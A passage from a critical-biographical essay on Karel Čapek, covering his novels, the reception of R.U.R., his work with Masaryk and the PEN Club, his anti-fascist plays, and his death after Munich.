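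Čapek made a related argument in the article "Rule by Machines", which Klíma quotes. He objects that people have made machines the standard for human order and count cars and telephones to measure progress. He thinks they should look instead at the value their civilisation puts on a human life. He sees no conflict between man and machine. In 1926 he had made the point to American newspaper readers with the example of the shield of Achilles, which Homer takes a whole song of the *Iliad* to describe. He wrote that an American factory could cast tens of thousands of such shields a day but could not produce *Iliads*.

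These texts fit badly with Čapek's reputation as a prophet of machine revolt. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* places the Robots first in a line of slaves ready to burst out of control, followed by HAL 9000 and the Terminator. That is fair as a history of influence. Čapek did write that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands", but he was talking about industry. In *R.U.R.*, commercial orders for Robots put production beyond human control well before the Robot Radius breaks a statue.

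Still, in the 1935 column Čapek is a little hard on people who misunderstood him. Domin calls the Robots living machines and compares making them to making a petrol motor, and the Robots later say that they used to be machines. Čapek was denying that machines could come alive. He cannot have meant literally that they could never take people's places, since in May 1920 he had described them doing the work of slaves.

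The scientists in *R.U.R. and the Vision of Artificial Life*, which MIT Press published in 2024 with a new translation, take Čapek's chemistry literally. Its editor, the chemical engineer Jitka Čejková, works with decanol droplets that move towards food and find their way out of mazes. She calls them liquid robots. Other contributors ask whether robots will feel pain and how people ought to treat them. Bolton enjoys the essays but finds it strange that they scarcely discuss the pride of people who try to create life. He adds that only one contributor mentions Damon.

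Čapek thought creating life in a test tube would be scientific bad taste, so these readers share his curiosity more than his scruples. In *R.U.R. a zkouška času*, from the larger Czech collection from which Čejková chose her essays, Stepney (2020) says she watched a performance without the epilogue and then skim-read a script. Without the epilogue, *R.U.R.* is a play in which artificial workers wipe out mankind, and the prophet's label fits it much better.

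### The novels

In *The Absolute at Large* (*Továrna na absolutno*, 1922), a machine called the Karburator turns matter completely into energy and makes power almost free. It also releases the essence of God. Everyone exposed to it becomes certain of an absolute truth, but these truths differ, and people go to war over them. One character concludes that the greater the thing people believe in, the more passionately they despise those who don't believe in it. The novel is a very funny farce about the dangers of doctrine, but Čapek makes his argument easy for himself by having his characters get their beliefs from exposure to a machine, when real believers can usually give some reason for theirs.

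*Krakatit* was first published in Prague in 1924, though it is sometimes dated to 1922. It is about an engineer, Prokop, who invents an explosive of almost atomic force. The novel fits the pattern loosely, because the explosive is never mass-produced and much of the danger comes from Prokop's own appetites. Klíma thinks Čapek put himself into Prokop, as he had into Domin, and then used quieter characters like Alquist to restrain himself, which, if so, would explain why Domin's speeches are so good.

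Čapek did not publish another fantastic novel for twelve years. The trilogy *Hordubal* (1933), *Meteor* (*Povětroň*, 1934) and *An Ordinary Life* (*Obyčejný život*, 1934) turns from the fate of mankind to the difficulty of knowing one person. In *Meteor*, a man who has fallen from the sky lies unconscious while others construct three incompatible accounts of who he is. Each account adds to the story of a stranger who would otherwise have none, and their differences do no harm, whereas the believers in *The Absolute at Large* kill one another over truths that cannot be reconciled.

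Čapek said that *War with the Newts* (*Válka s Mloky*, 1936) began with a sentence he had written the previous spring: the evolution that produced us need not have been the only possibility on this planet. He used nearly the same words in the June 1935 column about his Robots. In the novel, traders find intelligent newts in the South Pacific and put them to work. The newts learn quickly, people sell them weapons, and eventually the newts need more coastline and flood the continents to get it. Holý points out that they closely resemble the Robots, even in the silence that frightens people. He finds the same silence in Čapek's English letters of 1924, about an imperial exhibition at Wembley that displayed everything except the spirit of the empire's four hundred million people.

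In 1936 some critics decided that Čapek had given up relativism and written an anti-Fascist pamphlet in *War with the Newts*, and official Czech and Soviet literary historians kept to that view for decades. The novel does contain evidence for it, since the Chief Salamander is really Andreas Schultze, who like Hitler served in the ranks in the World War, and one chapter paraphrases Nazi theory. Klíma objects that the newts don't represent any single political force. They have no history or prejudices of their own, and they copy the civilisation they find, which worships success and quantity. On his reading, the disaster comes because people take no responsibility for what they make and sell. The appeal to "Working Newts" that Kinyon cites also supports Klíma's objection, because a parody of communist propaganda has no place in a purely anti-Nazi allegory.

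Klíma is right about most of the book, but he plays down how pointed it was. Čapek said that "the most pressing topical history" had forced him to write it, and he asked what we would say if some other animal claimed that its numbers gave it the sole right to the whole world. Readers in 1936 knew who was making such claims. When he finished the last chapter, on 27 September 1935, he noted that its main character was nationalism, and that mere reasons of state, economics and prestige will destroy us. He gave the novel none of the comfort he had added to *R.U.R.* All the factories, banks and nations go on supplying the newts, and the only person who blames himself is a doorkeeper who once let a sea captain in to see an industrialist.

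## Masaryk, the PEN Club and the stand against fascism

According to Klíma, Čapek decided as soon as Czechoslovakia was founded that he was partly responsible for how well the country thought and behaved. In this he was more like the doorkeeper in *War with the Newts* than the novel's politicians. His ways of acting on this responsibility included writing columns and getting people who disagreed into the same room.

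### The Friday Men and the Castle

On Friday afternoons, a group of writers, journalists and politicians known as the Friday Men met at Čapek's house in Prague. Cravens's *Čapek, Karel (1890–1938)* describes the group as a sort of debating society, with members of all political backgrounds. President Masaryk came too. He had limited power over the parties in parliament and relied on a network of people he trusted in the press, the universities and the ministries, known as the Castle. Čapek was useful to the Castle as a popular writer who agreed with the president and could explain his ideas to newspaper readers.

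By the summer of 1926 he was tired of this role. On 26 August he told Masaryk in a letter that he longed to feel like nothing but a man of letters, which was his vocation (quoted in Bilek and Bilkova, 2011, *Korespondence Karla Čapka a Huberta*). Two weeks later he told a friend that he was thoroughly sick of newspapers and of what people call politics.

That winter Čapek gave a New Year's Eve party for the Friday Men, with Masaryk as a guest. Three actors sang a comic carol as the Three Kings, made up as Karel Kramář, Jan Šrámek and Antonín Švehla, the leaders of three governing parties. Křivánek (2017) describes what followed in *Карел Чапек и чешкият ПЕН клуб*, a history of the Czech PEN Club published in Bulgarian. The Catholic daily *Čech* and the evening edition of Čapek's old paper, *Národní listy*, began a campaign of insults about the New Year's Eve party. Čapek defended himself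 in print and then sued. In March 1929 a court fined the evening edition's editor and made him publish the judgement, and several papers withdrew what they had said.

Both papers had some reason to object to the carol, though Křivánek calls it an innocent joke. *Národní listy* was the paper of Kramář's party, and Šrámek led the Catholic party. The president had spent an evening in a private house while actors made fun of his own government. This explains why Čapek's opponents no longer saw him as just a writer, though it doesn't excuse the insults.

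### Conversations with T. G. Masaryk

Čapek's greatest service to the president was the book *Hovory s T. G. Masarykem* ("Conversations with T. G. Masaryk"), published in three volumes in 1928, 1931 and 1935. The two men talked over several years, partly at Masaryk's summer residence at Topoľčianky in Slovakia. Čapek wrote up the conversations, and Masaryk corrected the drafts. The first two volumes recount Masaryk's life, and the third sets out his philosophy.

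In the life story, Čapek arranged their conversations by stages of Masaryk's life, from his village childhood through Vienna and Prague to the presidency. Masaryk speaks in the first person, and Čapek removed nearly all traces of himself as interviewer. In the German version, *Gespräche mit Masaryk*, Masaryk says that the new Czech university in Prague offered him a post and that he went. After a break, the text continues: "Gladly? Actually, unwillingly." He is answering a question that Čapek left out.

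The stories are often very small. Masaryk's parents had a school suit made for him from the uniform his father wore as a coachman, and the other boys laughed at it. As an apprentice locksmith in Vienna, he worked a machine that bent metal plates for boot heels. After three weeks, another apprentice stole his schoolbooks, including the atlas he used every evening to imagine travelling the world, and he ran home. Later, a former student shot himself and left Masaryk about 60,000 gulden. Masaryk used the money to pay his debts and finance a critical journal. People said he had got it for defending suicide, the subject of his first book. He tells Čapek that he would probably have been just as happy if he had remained a village blacksmith.

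These details make the president sound like someone in one of Čapek's columns. Masaryk admits to mistakes in both political theory and practice, but nobody in the book presses him on them. A reader cannot tell how much of the modesty is Masaryk's and how much comes from Čapek's selection. Because Masaryk corrected the drafts, the *Conversations* are closer to an authorised self-portrait than to an interview.

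Čapek speaks more in the third volume. In the chapter on knowledge he calls Masaryk a pragmatist but, as Váchová notes, immediately qualifies this as "Czech pragmatism", a leaning towards practice seen in how Czech thinkers combine philosophy with politics. He includes Comenius, the historian František Palacký and the journalist Karel Havlíček in this tradition, with Masaryk as their successor. Masaryk called his own outlook "concretism" (*konkretismus*), by which he meant that knowledge draws on the senses, feeling and will as well as reason.

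The exchange reveals more about Čapek than about Masaryk. William James's theory of truth, which Čapek had rejected as a student, is missing, and what remains would describe almost any serious thinker who entered public life. Placing the president in a line of national heroes also turns a question about knowledge into a compliment.

### President of the PEN Club

Čapek gained a public role through the PEN Club, an association of writers founded in London in 1921. According to PEN International's *History of the Czech Centre*, Otakar Vočadlo, a Czech lecturer in London, chose him to lead a Prague centre. Čapek knew English and French and had many contacts. He resisted at first, then agreed and visited the London club in the summer of 1924. The centre could hardly manage without a state subsidy, so back in Prague he won the support of Masaryk and the foreign minister, Edvard Beneš.

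Thirty-eight writers, editors, scholars and translators founded the Prague PEN Club on 15 February 1925 and made Čapek president, a post he held until March 1933. The club had about a hundred members by the end of 1925. It entertained foreign authors, partly doing the Foreign Ministry's work, and brought Czech writers together with Prague's German-language authors, such as Max Brod. Catholic writers such as Jaroslav Durych stayed away, as did most of the avant-garde at first. Čapek proposed a separate Slovak club, which opened in Bratislava in February 1932.

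The Czechoslovak PEN Club was in an awkward position because it stood for the free exchange of literature while its country restricted imports of books. Hungary wanted back the territory it had lost after the First World War, and in 1921 and 1922 the Czechoslovak authorities issued four decrees to keep Hungarian propaganda out of Slovakia. Hungarian delegates complained about the decrees at one PEN congress after another. Čapek wrote a comic account of these complaints, in which the chairman welcomes everybody in the name of cultural cooperation and then the Hungarian stands up to announce that one strange country closes its borders even to Hungarian recipes.

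But the Hungarian was right. The Prague committee looked into the restrictions and resolved to have them corrected. In April 1932 the Interior Ministry admitted non-political literature but continued to ban political works, leaving officials to decide which books were political. Čapek's connections probably helped secure the change, since ministers had reason to listen to a club they subsidised.

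He was much fiercer when foreigners criticised the republic. In December 1927 G. K. Chesterton, his favourite English author, published an article in his weekly about Czech exploitation of Slovakia. Čapek replied in an open letter that almost every statement in the article was false witness from a Christian point of view. He said he had visited Slovakia every year before and after the war, and suggested asking whether the article's author had done the same. He invited Chesterton to see for himself. The letter is good, and nearly all of it is in line with the Foreign Ministry's position.

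Čapek could refuse Masaryk, but his closeness to the president limited what he could credibly write. He offered to resign from the PEN presidency in January 1927, after the New Year's Eve affair, but let the committee dissuade him. When he resigned in 1933, Masaryk himself asked him to stay, and he left anyway. He had also chosen Masaryk's side before he had much to gain from it. But because he wrote the president's life with the president's help and ran a club on the government's money, he was badly placed to judge either the president or the government, and readers who already distrusted the Castle had no reason to take his word.

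### The failure of the intellectuals

Hitler became chancellor of Germany in January 1933, and PEN soon had to give up its rule of avoiding politics. Its congress at Dubrovnik that May condemned his regime, and the delegations from the German-speaking countries walked out. Čapek had left the presidency by then but remained on the Prague committee. He and the poet and translator Otokar Fischer immediately condemned the book burnings in Germany, and both helped refugee writers.

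In his essays of these years, Čapek asked why educated people had given way so easily. He discussed *The Revolt of the Masses* by the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who argued that the average person now imposed his tastes and opinions on everybody. Čapek agreed with much of this description, writing that the masses were trying to give their "barroom opinions the force of law". But according to Klíma, he saw a greater danger in individuals who failed in their duty, above all the intellectuals responsible for maintaining culture and the level of thought.

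Čapek defined culture as continuity with everything people have attempted before, and said it keeps alive an awareness of values so that we do not sink below them. If the educated stop maintaining it, he argued, the farmer, the worker and the tradesman, with their normal thoughts and morals, will no longer get a hearing. They will then look for something far beneath them, barbaric and violent. He called what had happened "a colossal betrayal by the intelligentsia".

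Čapek's charge fits the professors and writers who made scholarly arguments for burning books. It explains less convincingly how Hitler gained power. His party was already the largest in the German parliament in July 1932, at a time of mass unemployment that better philosophy would not have reduced. The charge does explain why there was so little resistance afterwards. Čapek also expected more of writers than of the people who voted for Hitler, which is odd, given that he had insisted that each person answers for his own opinions.

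Čapek is harsher on the whole age in his poem about Badajoz, a Spanish town that fascist bombers had destroyed. He writes an epitaph for a century that valued science, progress, work and technology, but valued death above them all. The English version in Carey's *Karel Capek* ends with "Dictators. War. A ruined town in Spain."

### *The White Disease* and *The Mother*

*The White Disease* (*Bílá nemoc*), which opened in January 1937, is about a man who does what Čapek had asked of intellectuals. In the preface, translated in *Karel Čapek’s Preface to Bílá Nemoc* (Čapek and Philmus 2001), Čapek credits the first idea to a friend, the physician Jiří Foustka, who had imagined a doctor discovering deadly rays and becoming a dictator. Čapek kept the doctor with mankind's fate in his hands but gave him a cure instead of the rays.

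An incurable disease is killing people in middle age and older, while a dictator, the Marshal, prepares for war. Dr Galén finds a remedy. He continues to treat the poor for free, but he refuses to treat the rich and powerful, or publish the remedy, until governments make peace. When the arms manufacturer Baron Krüg falls ill, Galén offers to cure him if he stops making weapons. The Marshal won't allow it, and Krüg kills himself. The Marshal then starts his war and catches the disease. He accepts Galén's terms, but on his way to treat him, Galén meets a crowd cheering for the war. He tells them that there must be no war, and they trample him to death and destroy his medicine.

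Galén is a pacifist, but he uses a kind of force when he lets people die whom he could save. He could answer that a war would kill many more, but Čapek had objected to this reasoning in 1924, when he told the communists that people who are suffering now can't wait for a better world. Galén's exception for the poor only reduces the difficulty, because a rich patient's pain is just as real. His threat to withhold treatment works on the Marshal, but only when the Marshal's own life is at stake. SF Encyclopedia finds that the play offers no hope, and the ending supports this, since ordinary people destroy the cure after the dictator has given in.

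*The Mother* (*Matka*, 1938) shows war through one family. The mother's husband, an officer, died in a colonial war. One son died doing medical research and another flying an aeroplane, and two more died on opposite sides of a civil war. The dead men all come back to talk to her, and all of them think they died for something. When an enemy invades and the radio calls for volunteers, her last living son, Toni, wants to go. She makes one argument after another against it to hide the fact that she needs him. The dead men fail to persuade her to let him go. Then she hears on the radio that the enemy is killing children, takes a rifle from the wall, gives it to Toni and tells him to go.

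Čapek's change of mind within a year was smaller than it looks. In January 1938 he was still making fun of the arms race in *Lidové noviny*, in a column about a man who takes a loaded revolver to work to ensure peaceful coexistence in the office (reprinted in Muzeum literatury's *Non-soldier on the front line*). But the two plays deal with different situations. Galén tries to stop his own country from attacking a weaker one, whereas the mother's country is under attack. Čapek had never argued that victims should not defend themselves, and in 1924 he had said that he would run to help the workers if anybody threatened to hang them. He was now prepared to ask more of people, and the mother has to give up the only person she has left.

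Toni's mother lets him defend other people's children, and Čapek made her decision easier by having the enemy kill children and by making Toni want to fight. Čapek discussed pacifism with Jindřich Groag, a lawyer in Brno, in letters that readers knew only in part until 2009. The letters also covered conscientious objection. The play avoids the harder question of whether a state may compel a man to fight against his conscience, because Toni is willing.

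### From the Prague congress to Munich

In June 1937 the PEN congress in Paris accepted Čapek's proposal to hold the next congress in Prague, as Rudé právo's *Kongres Pen-Klubů v Paříži ve znamení protifašistické myšlenky* (1937) reported. By the time the Prague congress opened on 26 June 1938, Germany had taken Austria and was threatening Czechoslovakia. Čapek organised it with his successor as president, Anna Marie Tilschová, and the secretary, Jiřina Tůmová. They timed it to coincide with the Sokol movement's huge gymnastics festival, and the army served the delegates goulash from a field kitchen. The aim was to show two hundred foreign guests a working democracy and so refute German propaganda that Czechoslovakia persecuted its German citizens.

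Čapek spoke on 29 June about the purity and usefulness of literature, and the next day he thanked the visitors for their support. H. G. Wells, who led the British delegation, was a guest at Čapek's house. Jules Romains came with the French and spoke enthusiastically for Czechoslovak democracy. Hnilica (2025), in *Rok 1938*, identifies Romains as the president of PEN International at the time.

Three months later, in September, France and Britain gave way to Hitler. After the government in Prague accepted their demands, Čapek published "Modlitba tohoto večera" ("Prayer for This Evening") in *Lidové noviny*. The Munich Agreement followed at the end of the month. Romains said he was satisfied with its results, and his countryman André Maurois, who had also enjoyed the congress, defended the agreement as lawful and moral. The congress had failed as cultural diplomacy, though its contacts later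 helped people in danger get visas and leave the country.

Beneš, who had succeeded Masaryk as president in 1935, resigned on 5 October. Čapek wrote to him the next day, and *120 let od narození Edvarda Beneše* (Beneš and Čapek 2004) reprints the letter with Beneš's reply. Right-wing newspapers needed somebody to blame for the disaster. Masaryk was dead and Beneš soon went abroad, but Čapek was still in Prague. In November and December the newspapers ran a slander campaign against him and Josef. Durych, one of the first Friday Men, joined in, though Čapek had considered him a friend. Čapek answered his accusers in late November in the article "Jak to bylo" ("How It Was").

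Čapek turned down a chance to go to England. In December, after working on flood damage at his summer house, he caught what seemed to be flu. He recovered, then relapsed with a kidney infection and pneumonia in both lungs. He had suffered from spinal disease all his life and smoked heavily. He died on 25 December 1938, though Křivánek gives the 26th.

The National Museum and the National Theatre refused to hold Čapek's funeral, so the abbot of Strahov monastery, a fellow member of PEN, conducted a service at Vyšehrad. A miner spoke for the miners of Kladno and Slaný, and Josef Hora, who had written "Karel Čapek's Errors" for the communist daily in 1924, spoke for the writers.

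### The Nobel Prize and the Gestapo

That autumn, at Louis Aragon's suggestion, eleven French writers had called on their colleagues to seek the Nobel Prize for Čapek. Biographies often credit him with seven nominations, but records in the Nobel archive confirm only six. *Nomination for Nobel Prize in Literature* lists ten Prague professors as his nominators for 1932, and professors nominated him again in 1933, 1934, 1935, 1937 and 1938.

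Cravens says that French writers repeatedly asked the Nobel committee to give Čapek the prize, and that the Swedes refused for fear of offending Nazi Germany. He also says the committee asked Čapek for something that would offend no one, and Čapek replied that he had already written his doctoral dissertation. The joke sounds like him, but the nominators in those six years were all Czech professors, not French writers. Fear of Hitler's government also can't explain the refusal in 1932, before Hitler took power.

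The claim that the Gestapo listed him as "public enemy number two" is less well supported. Křivánek's detailed account of his last months does not include it, and SF Encyclopedia says only that the Germans planned to arrest him. Without a Gestapo document that gives the ranking, the claim is best left out. German agents did come to the house for Čapek after Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939, apparently unaware that he was dead. They took away his widow, Olga Scheinpflugová, for questioning and later released her. In September they arrested Josef, who died in the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp in April 1945. His name is on Karel's gravestone, with the words "Grave far away".

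The communists who took power in 1948 had their own reasons to dislike Čapek. Carey reports that the authorities banned all his books in the early 1950s and then allowed only those connected with the fight against fascism. Official critics therefore had good reason to read *War with the Newts* as an anti-Nazi pamphlet, since that reading kept it in print. Restrictions eased in the 1960s. By the 1980s the publishing house Československý spisovatel was publishing his collected works, including the university essays on pragmatism and aesthetics, but Czech readers had to wait until 1990 for a reissue of the whole survey in which he had explained why he was not a communist.
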